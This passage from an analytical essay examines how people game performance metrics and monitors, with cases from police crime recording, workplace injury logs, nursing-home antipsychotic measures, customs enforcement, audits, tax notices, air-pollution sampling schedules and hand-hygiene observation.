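Downgrading distorts a trend only if it becomes more or less common over time. If police record 80% of burglaries as burglaries every year, the count is always too low but rises and falls in step with the real number. Some downgrading in Washington appears to predate Smith. WUSA9 obtained an earlier email in which a captain told officers to stop recording thefts of property worth less than $25 as second-degree theft and to use taking property without right instead. Downgrading can explain the fall in crime since 2023 only if it increased after that year. Several officers believe it did, but none of the published findings measures any increase.

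Homicides have fallen every year since 2023, and a homicide is much harder to reclassify than a theft. The Democratic staff also cite emergency-room visits and gunshot sensors. Serious violence therefore seems very likely to have fallen substantially. This evidence does not establish what happened to theft, which accounts for most of the documented downgrading and leaves no body or gunshot to give the police an independent reason to open a file.

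More accurate recording can also make crime appear to rise. By mid-May 2026, police data showed killings down 36% and robberies down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%. Officers who know that investigators are reading their reports may now be recording assaults that they would previously have downgraded. If r for these assaults had been 0.6, a rise to about 0.82 would explain the whole increase even if the number of assaults had not changed. But a starting value as low as 0.6 would imply far more downgraded assaults than the prosecutors' draft suggests, so at least part of the increase in assaults is probably real.

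### Injuries that workers do not report

In the police case, officers usually had a report and chose how to classify it, but an injured worker can keep an injury out of the record altogether. US employers generally have to log work injuries that need more than first aid, and clients and insurers often judge employers by the number logged. Some employers pass this pressure on to staff by rewarding them for a period without injuries.

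A shared bonus for avoiding recorded injuries can discourage workers from reporting them. Suppose a crew of 20 will each receive $100 if the month passes without a recorded injury, and on the 28th one of them sprains a wrist. Reporting it costs that worker $100 and the other 19 a total of $1,900. A worker who can still do the job will be tempted to strap up the wrist and keep quiet, and colleagues may encourage this. A broken leg will still enter the record because nobody can hide it. The injuries missing from the log will therefore be mostly minor ones, which might have warned the employer about a hazard before it caused something worse.

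Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*, studied industrial workers whose managers aimed for zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% told the researchers that such a problem had led to lost time or restricted duties. Problems that serious should normally be recorded, so by these figures no more than about one in six was. The true share is uncertain because workers may blame their jobs for some pain that has other causes. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals, managers' failure to respond to earlier reports, and a belief that pain was a normal part of work or ageing.

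Medical records avoid some of the uncertainty in workers' own accounts. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with records from their insurance programme. Contractors with a good safety climate, where employees thought the company took safety seriously, had left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged. Those with a poor climate had left out 81%. If two such contractors each had 100 injuries to log, the one with the good climate would report 53 and the other 19. A client who trusted the logs would think the contractor with the good climate was almost three times as dangerous.

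Neither study isolates the effect of rewards, because companies that offer prizes for zero injuries may differ from others in many ways. The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Workplace Safety and Health*, estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. It found little rigorous research on whether these programmes suppress injury reports, and the few relevant studies did not establish that they do. Experts it consulted nevertheless believed that rewards for low injury rates could have this effect. There is strong evidence that many injuries go unrecorded, but the claim that bonuses are a main cause rests more on the incentive itself and on what workers and managers say.

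### Simulated computer activity

Some employers monitor office staff, especially those working from home, by measuring how long their computers are active. The software usually counts any mouse movement or key press as activity. A cheap device or a program can fake this activity. Some devices physically move the mouse, while others plug into the computer and send the signals a mouse would send. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working, according to regulatory filings reported by Bloomberg.

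A worker who types for five hours and runs an input-simulating device for another two will show seven active hours. The extra two are padding if the worker was asleep. But if the worker was reading a printed contract or talking to a client on the phone, which the software counts as idle time, seven hours is more accurate than the five it would have recorded without the device. An employer who finds the device knows that the activity figure is false, but still needs to look at the work to find out whether any is missing.

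### Token leaderboards

In 2026 the same problem appeared with AI tools. Companies that had spent heavily on the tools wanted staff to use them, and each person's token use was a convenient measure. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and competing for a higher rank became known as "tokenmaxxing".

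An employee can easily run up tokens by giving a model far more material than a question requires, asking for the same work several times, or leaving an AI agent running overnight on a task nobody needs. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the only limit on manipulation is its cost to the manipulator. Here the employer pays for the tokens while the employee rises in the ranking, so almost nothing limits the employee except the effort of thinking up tasks. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, an employee who wastes 500 million tokens a month costs the company $1,500, and a thousand such employees would cost it $1.5 million.

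This kind of padding will pass a check that would expose a false entry, because the tokens, like the Soviet factory's oversized nails, are real. An auditor who compared the leaderboard with the supplier's invoices would find that they matched. To discover the waste, someone has to examine what the models produced and check whether anyone used it.

Both leaderboards came down within the year. Their defenders argued that the rankings encouraged people to try tools they would otherwise have ignored. This is a reasonable aim, and some wasteful use may be worth paying for while people learn what a new tool can do. But a ranking by total tokens most encourages people near the top, who have already tried the tools, and does little to encourage someone ranked 40,000th. A company that wanted people to experiment could have counted how many of them used the tools on, say, five days in a month. Some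 people would still have opened the tools without needing them, but this would have cost only a few cents each.

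## Switching to conduct the metric does not count

A police captain who relabels a theft changes the record of something that has already happened. People can also switch to a different act that serves the same purpose but falls outside the metric's definition. For example, the manager in the message-scanning firm leaves a colleague out of meetings instead of insulting her in writing. If he replaces six of every ten insults this way, coverage falls and the count drops by 60%, although he treats her no better.

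In the multitask model, a bonus for speed drew the reviewer's effort away from careful judgement. The manager here still wants the same thing as before, but has found a way to get it that nobody counts. The switch may do some good if the substitute is less harmful than the original, or it may make matters worse, so we cannot tell from the switch alone whether the metric helped.

### The antipsychotic measure in American nursing homes

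Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia and similar illnesses. They can also sedate, and some nursing homes have used them to quiet residents with dementia. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and warns that they increase the risk of death in elderly patients who have it. In 2011 federal investigators found that 83% of the claims they studied for newer antipsychotics in nursing homes were for unapproved uses.

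The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees nearly 16,000 nursing homes, began tracking antipsychotic use in 2012. Its metric is the percentage of long-stay residents (those in a home for at least 101 days) who receive these drugs. In 2015 CMS added the metric to the star rating that families consult when choosing a home, so it became a target. The homes supply the data themselves, in regular assessments of each resident. CMS leaves out residents whose assessments list schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, which is sensible in principle, since someone with schizophrenia may well need the drugs.

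A home can therefore improve its figure without giving residents fewer drugs that act on the brain. It can prescribe a drug from another class instead, which lowers s, or record a resident with dementia as having schizophrenia, which lowers the recording rate r because the measure is still meant to count that resident.

### Fewer antipsychotics, more anticonvulsants

*Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022), from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, examined prescriptions for long-stay residents aged 65 and over. It used claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Psychotropic drugs here are all drugs that affect mental processes and behaviour, including anticonvulsants, which doctors mainly use for epilepsy and nerve pain, and antidepressants.

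| Share of residents with a prescription | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotic | 31% | 22% |
| Anticonvulsant | 28% | 40% |
| Any psychotropic drug | about 80% | about 80% |

The fall in antipsychotics appears real. The investigators counted prescriptions that pharmacies had filled, so a home could not have produced the fall by changing its assessments. They concluded that use had shifted from one class of drug to another.

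The constant 80% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers 19 categories of drug, and a resident who comes off an antipsychotic but keeps taking an antidepressant still counts. The figure could have stayed flat even if many residents were taking fewer drugs. The rise in anticonvulsants is stronger evidence, but doctors may have been prescribing more of them for pain. The investigators did not read medical records or judge whether any of the prescriptions were medically needed. They also could not infer the reason for a prescription from Medicare drug claims, which do not include a diagnosis. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended adding one, but CMS declined, partly because it feared that rejected claims could delay patients' medicines.

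It would help to know whether the residents who came off antipsychotics were the same people who started anticonvulsants, and whether anticonvulsant prescribing rose as quickly among old people living at home, to whom the measure did not apply. Without these comparisons, substitution is a plausible explanation for some of the rise, but how much is unknown. Any residents who were switched also took on different risks, since several anticonvulsants carry warnings about dangers such as liver failure and suicidal behaviour.

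CMS had anticipated the problem. Its guidance to inspectors says other psychotropic drugs should not increase while a home is reducing antipsychotics, unless residents have a clinical need for them. An inspector could cite a home for breaking this rule, but the antipsychotic measure in the home's star rating would still improve.

### Diagnoses that take residents out of the count

Suppose a home gives antipsychotics to 30 of its 100 long-stay residents, so its figure is 30%. If staff record 20 of those 30 as having schizophrenia, CMS drops the 20 from the calculation. The figure falls to 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, even though nobody's treatment has changed.

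To find such cases, the 2022 investigators took each resident whose home had reported schizophrenia and searched Medicare's records of medical visits, treatments, tests and supplies for the same diagnosis in that year or the year before. Someone with a serious mental illness should normally have a record of it there. The number of residents with a reported diagnosis but no matching record rose 194%, from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019, while the total number reported as having schizophrenia rose 35%. More than three quarters of the 19,009 had a claim for an antipsychotic.

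Most homes had few such residents, but in 99 homes they made up at least a fifth of all residents. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a matching record. The measure left out 29 residents of that home who were on antipsychotics.

An unmatched diagnosis can be true. A resident whose illness has been stable for decades might go two years without anyone billing Medicare for it. But such cases would not explain why the number almost tripled in the four years after CMS added the measure to the star rating. The comparison also misses any false diagnosis that a doctor entered on a bill.

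False diagnoses of the kind this check can detect probably explain only a small part of the national improvement, although they could explain nearly all of it in some homes. CMS reports that its measure fell by 39% between 2011 and late 2021, to 14.5%, which implies a starting point of about 24%. In a home with 80 long-stay residents, that is about seven fewer people on antipsychotics. The unmatched residents with antipsychotic claims come to about one per home.

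### What staff told inspectors

Matched records cannot show why a home entered a diagnosis. In March 2026 the inspector general published two reports based on 40 CMS inspections from 2018 to 2021. The inspectors had interviewed staff, residents and families.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) concerns the homes' reasons for using the drugs. One home gave them to a woman over 100 who carried dolls and spoke happily about her "babies". A psychiatrist at another home told an inspector that the drugs were more for the staff's benefit.

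The companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), describes how homes hid this use. A director of nursing called it common knowledge that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". Some homes had software that alerted nurses when a resident was on an antipsychotic without the diagnosis. At one, a nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in one day after a caller told him that the drugs were "triggering something". Officials at one company gave staff a list of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma, that they could treat as under a "schizophrenia umbrella". Staff at several homes also sent CMS "corrections" that made accurate past assessments inaccurate.

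One home's figure fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. If it had 100 long-stay residents and kept 80 of them on antipsychotics, it would have had to give the diagnosis to 79 of the 80 to reach 5%. Either it diagnosed almost everyone who took the drugs, or it also reduced its use of antipsychotics.

The labels affected care as well as ratings. Some homes treated residents with dementia as though they had schizophrenia, and sometimes blamed the symptoms of an infection on the supposed mental illness. Families often did not know about the diagnosis. This fits Campbell's warning that pressure on an indicator can corrupt the work it is meant to monitor.

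The HHS Office of Inspector General chose the 40 inspections partly because they contained citations for wrongly adding schizophrenia to records, so the sample cannot show how common the practice was. The inspections also predate several of CMS's countermeasures, and investigators did not check the inspection reports for accuracy. Still, staff had little reason to invent admissions that could get their employer fined, so the reports are good evidence that some homes falsified diagnoses to improve their ratings.

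In Connole (2026), *OIG Hits SNFs Hard on Antipsychotics Use, RN Experts Want Perspective*, a trade newsletter article, the American Health Care Association objected that the sampled homes were "specifically selected" and not indicative of national trends. That is a fair criticism of the 2026 reports, but not of the 2022 comparison, which covered the whole country. Connole adds that fewer than 1% of homes have had their quality rating affected by a dementia-care or schizophrenia audit. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many homes CMS audited, and it would be consistent with serious abuse in a small number of homes. The 99 homes from 2022 were also fewer than 1%. The article also quotes a nurse who said antipsychotics helped control her father's aggression when he had dementia and lived in a nursing home, where the family feared he would hurt someone. The right level of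 use is therefore above zero, and a home's percentage does not show which prescriptions were justified.

CMS replied that the examples came from its own inspections, so its inspectors had already found and dealt with them. Since 2023 it has audited homes' schizophrenia records and lowered the ratings of homes whose records were inaccurate. It also planned to introduce a revised measure on 28 January 2026 that uses insurance records to check the diagnoses that exclude residents from the measure and to find drugs that homes failed to report. This should stop a home from removing a resident from the measure just by recording a false diagnosis, unless a doctor is willing to bill for it. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the three recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General, which lists all three as unimplemented.

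### A customs reform with a comparison group

The nursing-home figures do not show what doctors would have prescribed without the measure. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) has a better comparison, because a change in Philippine customs inspections applied to imports from only some countries.

The Philippine government hired private firms to inspect goods before they left certain countries, to stop importers from understating the goods' value to pay less duty. During the period studied, the inspections covered shipments from nine Asian countries. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, and importers avoided inspection by splitting large consignments or declaring low values. The government cut the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

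Importers responded quickly. Shipments declared at between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply after the first cut and fell just as sharply after the second. Yang compared the months before May with those after November and found that shipments between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the nine countries, relative to imports from elsewhere. Over the same period, the share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials duty-free and without the inspection, rose by 2.7 points.

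The total share of imports using an exempt route rose slightly, but chance could explain the rise, so the reform may have had no effect on duty avoidance overall. Some of the new traffic may have been legal, such as if manufacturers moved their factories into the zones. But local informants told Yang that some goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market.

### Why a switch can leave more cheating than before

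Yang's model shows who will switch. Let T be the duty an importer would owe if honest, and x the share of imports smuggled. Smuggling by a given method saves Tx, but costs cx² + F. Here c reflects costs that grow with the amount smuggled, such as the risk of detection, and F is the fixed cost of setting up the method. The importer does best with

x = T / 2c, for a net gain of T² / 4c − F

An importer with T = 100, in thousands of dollars, can split shipments or use an export zone. Splitting shipments has c = 100 and no fixed cost, so the importer would smuggle half the goods and gain 25. Using an export zone has c = 80 but costs 15 to set up. The importer would smuggle 62.5% of the goods that way but gain only 16.25 after the setup cost, so it prefers to split shipments.

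Now the government doubles the cost of splitting to c = 200. If the importer kept splitting, they would smuggle 25% of the goods and gain 12.5. Using the zone would gain them 16.25, so they switch to it, and their smuggling rises from 50% to 62.5%. Stricter enforcement has increased smuggling because it pushed the importer to pay for a method that is cheaper to use on a large scale.

A smaller importer with T = 40 continues to split shipments but cuts smuggling from 20% to 10%, as the government hoped. Using the zone would gain this importer only 5, which would not cover the set-up cost of 15. Displacement should therefore be greatest where the most money is at stake, and Yang did find more of it for products with high tariffs and large import volumes. This also suggests that importers were avoiding duty and not just inspection delays, which would be the same whatever the tariff.

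### Audits that discouraged auctions

The substitute may still be partly monitored. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied how government audits affected purchasing by public bodies in Chile. Officials could hold an auction open to any qualified firm or, with a suitable justification, give a contract directly to a supplier of their choice. The government was promoting auctions as the more competitive method, and the national audit agency expected its audits to encourage their use.

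In 2011 and 2012 the agency used a secret score, based largely on size, to help decide which bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. They also put a smaller share of their spending through auctions, by about 7 to 9 points, and a larger share through direct contracts, by about 6 to 8 points.

These figures compare bodies on either side of the cutoff, but for most of them, the side they fell on did not change whether they were audited. The effect of an audit itself should therefore be several times larger. Scaling up the figures gives a drop in auctions of 38 to 49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that the data are too imprecise to make this estimate reliable.

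The audit agency's checklist may explain this. It contained 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions and between four and seven aimed at direct contracts. If an official makes a mistake on 2% of the steps that auditors check, an auction would produce about one infraction on average and a direct contract about 0.1. The real gap was smaller because auditors also examine delivery and other matters common to both. In 105 contracts that the agency audited in more detail for the study, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and led to twice as many detected infractions.

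Officials cared about these infractions even though formal penalties were rare. In a survey with 213 responses, 73% considered the overall consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their income the following year. Officials seem to have learned from being audited which procedure was safer. An official who wanted to avoid trouble could take more care or choose a procedure with fewer steps to get wrong.

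The change also led officials to award more contracts to firms that had supplied them before and to small and local firms, and there were signs of higher prices. The effect roughly halved in the second year. By then some of the bodies below the cutoff had been audited themselves, and officials elsewhere may have heard which purchases auditors scrutinised.

### Corrected revenue and new costs

Firms in Ecuador that corrected the revenue on their tax returns offset almost all of the correction by changing another line. The tax authority could estimate a firm's revenue from its customers' purchase records, credit-card sales and customs data. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less than this estimate, asking them to amend their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) compared the returns before and after the notices in *Dodging the Taxman*.

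Only 11% to 19% of firms in each round filed an amendment after the notice. Those that raised their reported revenue after being told the authority's figure raised it by an average of 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy. But firms in all rounds also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so the tax they owed on profit changed little.

An example notice in the paper shows reported revenue of $190,500 against the authority's figure of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. If the firm had earned that extra $64,800 with no extra costs, it would have owed about $13,800 more in tax. If it responded as firms did on average, its taxable profit would rise by about $2,400 and its tax by about $500. But a tax official who looked only at the gap between the two revenue figures would see that the firm had closed most of it.

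Some of the added costs may have been real. Firms had a reason to leave out both sales and costs, because a business that looks small attracts less attention. A firm that revealed hidden sales might also claim the matching costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that hidden real costs or honest error explain most of the pattern. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the profit rate on the added part should resemble the rate they first reported, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. Many had also reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident when the missing sales are worth tens of thousands of dollars.

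All the returns covered earlier years, so the firms could not have changed how they did business in response to the notices. They at least partly replaced one form of misreporting with another. The notices brought in about $2 million. If the firms that amended their returns had matched the authority's figure and left their reported costs unchanged, the notices would have brought in about $23 million.

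### When to expect a switch

People often have several possible substitutes, but they do not choose one that serves their purpose badly just because it is weakly monitored. Philippine importers, for example, could also have avoided inspection by shipping goods in batches worth less than $500. Hardly any did, presumably because packing and paperwork for so many shipments would have cost too much.

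Among substitutes that work, people tend to choose those that are hardest to check. Chilean officials justified more than half of the increase in direct contracts by claiming an emergency. Auditors find this claim difficult to disprove later, and officials can make almost any purchase urgent by delaying it long enough. Ecuadorian firms most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", and they raised administrative costs more often than production costs, which are easier to verify.

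Before attaching a target to a metric, an organisation can therefore ask what else would give people the same result, how easily they could switch to it, and how closely anyone would monitor it. In a nursing home, an anticonvulsant can give staff the same result as an antipsychotic. It is as easy for a doctor to prescribe and takes a nurse no more time to give, and the antipsychotic measure does not count it. Patient, drug-free care is the substitute CMS wanted, but it takes staff time that many homes do not have. One director of nursing told inspectors that "Medication is fastest and easiest." In 2019, 81% of residents had a claim for a psychotropic drug in homes with at most 15 minutes of registered-nurse time per resident per day, compared with 75% in homes with more than an hour. That gap may partly reflect differences between the residents.

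The revised CMS measure makes a false schizophrenia diagnosis harder to use but still counts only antipsychotics, so it may increase the pressure to switch residents to other drugs. CMS has told its inspectors to look for inappropriate use of anticonvulsants. Whether this is enough will depend on how often they look and what happens to the homes they catch.

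## Behaving differently when and where the monitor is on

A nursing home that expects an inspector on Tuesday can bring in extra staff for the day and send them home on Wednesday. The inspector sees the right kind of conduct, but at an unrepresentative time. In the message-scanning firm, staff who know that the scanner runs only in the first week of each month can wait until the second week to send insults. Coverage s falls in both cases, even though the monitor works as designed.

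People can behave well just for the monitor only if they know when or where it is on and can change their conduct quickly. A week's notice of an inspection does little for a nursing home that would need three months to hire nurses. Even a home with spare nurses on call gains nothing if the inspector arrives unexpectedly and leaves within the hour.

### One day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in outdoor air and decides which counties meet them, using readings from monitors that state and local agencies run. Factories that want to expand in a failing county must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs, and the federal government can withhold money for roads. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample only one day in six,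 and it published each year's sampling calendar the year before.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to estimate air pollution on the other five days. The satellite instrument estimates how many particles are in the air from how much sunlight they block. It passes over at about 10:30 each morning and takes readings for squares 10 km wide. These readings include particles high above the ground, but the instrument works the same way every day, and local agencies cannot influence it.

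Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on sampling days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were similar across the five unmonitored days and dipped only on the sixth, the sampling day.

A six-day cycle suits this comparison because almost nothing else follows one. Sampling days fall on each day of the week in turn, and the weather has no six-day pattern. Zou still checked whether something other than monitoring could explain the gap. Sites that sampled every day showed no dip on the calendar's sampling days. Neither did the areas around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the same calendar but are not used to enforce a legal limit. At 490 sites that eventually closed, the gap between the calendar's sampling days and other days was about 2.1% while they operated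 and disappeared after they closed.

### Where the gap was largest

The gap was close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean. It exceeded 7% when the county's average for the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time for fine particles (those up to 2.5 micrometres across). Pollution in earlier or later months did not predict the gap.

A gap of 7% can decide whether a county passes. Suppose pollution averages 14.5 micrograms on the county's sampling days and is 7% higher on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The average over all six days is then about 15.3, and the county should fail. With a gap of 1.6%, the true average would be 14.7, and the county should pass. The 7% case is extreme, since the EPA averages three years of readings and few counties would have a gap that large for all three years.

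Polluters seem to have cut back on sampling days without polluting more on other days. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what would have been its sampling days and hardly changed on the rest. Little pollution had moved between days, so this was not displacement in the strict sense. Residents got slightly cleaner air one day in six, and the EPA treated that day as typical.

The evidence about who was responsible is indirect, because Zou did not observe any factory changing its output. Counties with the largest gaps tended to have dirty air and a record of failing the standard. They were also more likely to have many jobs in mining or in making wood products. Wood-product plants typically ran at about 60% of capacity, which would let them put off some work for a day. Coal-fired power stations often run around the clock and cannot easily delay work.

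Local governments may have contributed to the national gap. Many issue alerts when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 alerts from 2004 to 2013, an alert was about 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day. The roughly 100 extra alerts are too few to explain much of the gap, but they suggest that some officials knew the sampling schedule and acted on it.

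Sites that sampled one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. A factory that cuts back every third day loses twice as much production as one that cuts back every sixth. However, Zou detected a response at the one-in-three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

### Monitors that stop before bad days

An agency that runs a monitor can switch it off when it expects pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for signs of this. State agencies often forecast air quality as well as measure it, and a monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period. The EPA generally leaves missing days out of the average, so the average understates pollution if those days were dirtier than the rest.

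The study begins with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. On 9 September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but some people suspected that someone had switched the monitor off to hide the pollution. Because the readings stopped three days before the lanes closed, anyone who did so would have needed to know of the plan in advance.

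Mu and colleagues examined how often the monitor produced readings around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, without trying to settle what happened that week. It normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings. The figure was 10 percentage points lower in the seven days around an alert and about 29 points lower on the alert day itself, or six more missing readings than usual across the 21 alert days. When the researchers moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a seven-day difference as large as the real one.

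The same test, repeated on 1,359 monitors across the country, flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. The threshold would flag about 68 by chance, so a large minority of the flagged monitors may be false positives. But the excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts, and these were clustered geographically. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, compared with about four expected by chance. It flagged very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia.

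When Mu and colleagues showed these results to EPA officials, the officials suggested that agencies might be servicing monitors to prepare them for an expected period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared for. That is a good reason not to service monitors at such times, but a well-meaning manager could still have caused the gaps, for instance by booking a service that overran.

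Flagged monitors were also more common in counties that had failed a federal standard, which fits a motive to hide pollution. However, those counties may also issue more alerts, which would make any pattern easier for the test to detect.

The readings are biased whatever the motive. In the first version of the paper, Mu and colleagues used nearby monitors, where there were any, to estimate fine-particle levels on missing days. At flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms, and the missing days included more very polluted days than the recorded days did. Unflagged monitors showed no such difference.

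### The Inspector General's analysis

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) looked for both kinds of behaviour. It used published estimates of daily fine-particle levels for each square kilometre, which combine satellite data, weather and ground readings. From 2014 to 2020, pollution was on average about 4% higher when sites that sample daily were offline, and about 9% higher when sites that sample every third day were offline. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

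Zou found almost the reverse, a gap at one-in-six sites and none at the others. Behaviour may have changed after 2013, when Zou's data end. The newer report's national analysis was also much cruder. It compared online and offline days without adjusting for season, weather or differences between sites, and it included days with wildfire smoke. Its pollution estimates came from a model that used ground readings. If that model is more accurate near a monitor on days when the monitor is working, part of the gap could come from the model.

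The EPA Office of Inspector General also tested each site separately, which gives more useful evidence.

| | Daily sites | Intermittent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 609 | 423 |
| Significantly dirtier air when offline | 22 | 151 |
| Significantly dirtier air when online | 24 | 17 |

At daily sites, the differences went about equally in both directions, as expected if wildfires and other chance events caused them. At intermittent sites, they were heavily lopsided, which wildfires don't explain because they are no more likely on unmonitored days. Still, some gaps are so large that factories are unlikely to be the cause. At one California site, the air was worse by 13.5 micrograms on offline days, which is more than the current annual limit of 9. A site could also be offline because a scheduled reading was missing, so the test cannot distinguish polluters who timed their emissions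 to the monitoring schedule from agencies that failed to take readings on bad days.

Of the 173 sites where the air was dirtier when the monitor was offline, 31 met the current limit but would have exceeded it once the inspectors allowed for the gap. The inspectors stressed that they found no malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them. Industry representatives had told the agency that following the calendar would not be worth the cost to a factory.

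The EPA stopped posting the calendar publicly in December 2024. It promised a tool to screen for suspicious sites by the end of January 2026. In an interview that month, Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), an official from the inspector's office could not say whether the EPA was using such methods yet.

A company that can see readings as they arrive can still game a monitor when the monitoring calendar is withheld. In 2017 the Texas environmental agency gave one company air-quality data every five minutes. According to a news organisation cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company used the data to adjust its emissions and keep readings low at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma had given the company's plant there similar access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

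### Upstream and downstream

A water monitor on a river picks up pollution only from upstream, so officials whose careers depend on its readings have reason to press factories upstream but little reason to press those just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) found that polluting factories immediately upstream of a station emitted over 57% less organic pollution than those immediately downstream. The upstream factories were also more than 24% less productive, presumably because pollution controls are costly.

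Factories on either side of a station should otherwise be much alike. The difference in productivity did not appear in industries that pollute little, and it emerged only after the government linked officials' promotion to water quality. The comparison does not show whether the downstream factories became dirtier or stayed as they were while the upstream ones cleaned up. In either case, the readings would make the river as a whole look cleaner than it was, but pollution would have moved only if the downstream factories became dirtier.

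According to La Nauze and Tan's *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, Axbard and Deng (2024) studied 177 Chinese cities and found that firms within 10 km of a new air quality monitor were more likely to face enforcement than firms further away.

### Hospital staff under observation

Hospitals commonly measure hand hygiene by sending someone to watch staff. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo that also installed sensors in two rooms. When observers were present, they recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of the occasions when they should have, and the sensors recorded 70.6%. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3%.

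Lenient observers can't explain the higher rate under observation, because the sensors recorded it too. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the unobserved figure covers both day and night and came from an enhanced version of the system. But that figure is based on more than 26,000 occasions, compared with 490 when an observer was present. A hospital that relied on its observers would be judging itself on a very small sample with an unusually high rate.

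Researchers call this change in behaviour the Hawthorne effect. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites studies since 2009 in which compliance was 30 to 34 percentage points higher under open observation than under secret observation. It also cites Hagel and colleagues, whose electronic dispensers recorded 21 uses an hour with an observer present and 8 without. Hourly counts are harder to interpret than percentages, because observers may choose to visit when the ward is busy.

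According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect depends on how many opportunities staff have to clean their hands, how low compliance normally is and how easy it is to comply. Hand-cleaning is very easy to adjust, since a nurse who notices an observer need only reach for the dispenser. Staff soon notice even covert observers. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a trial of reminder signs, the observers had a cover story but still limited each visit to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that staff cleaned their hands more once observers had been on the ward for about that long.

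Hospital patients may benefit while inspectors are present. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined accreditation visits, which begin without notice and last several days. Staff cannot prepare for the exact date, but they soon know that inspectors have arrived. Among older patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions.

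The effect is small, and its lower limit was close to zero. But a lower death rate is much harder to stage than tidiness, and because the hospitals did not choose the week, their patients should have been about as ill as in other weeks. If the effect is real, the hospitals could provide slightly safer care than they usually did. The study cannot show what staff did differently.

### Deliberate timing or a reaction to being watched?

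A nurse who sees an observer may clean her hands to raise the recorded score, or because the observer reminds her to. The recorded rate is too high either way, but the hospital should respond differently. If observers work as reminders, the hospital could put up better reminders for the hours when no observer is there. If staff are trying to raise the score, it needs checks they cannot anticipate, such as visits at random times.

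Comparing observed with unobserved periods measures both effects together. This is true of the São Paulo sensors and of comparisons between open and secret observers. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* found that, with dispensers that log each use, ten observation periods over five weeks were enough to detect a statistically significant effect. A hospital can therefore measure its own Hawthorne effect with fairly little observation, but this will not reveal the motive.

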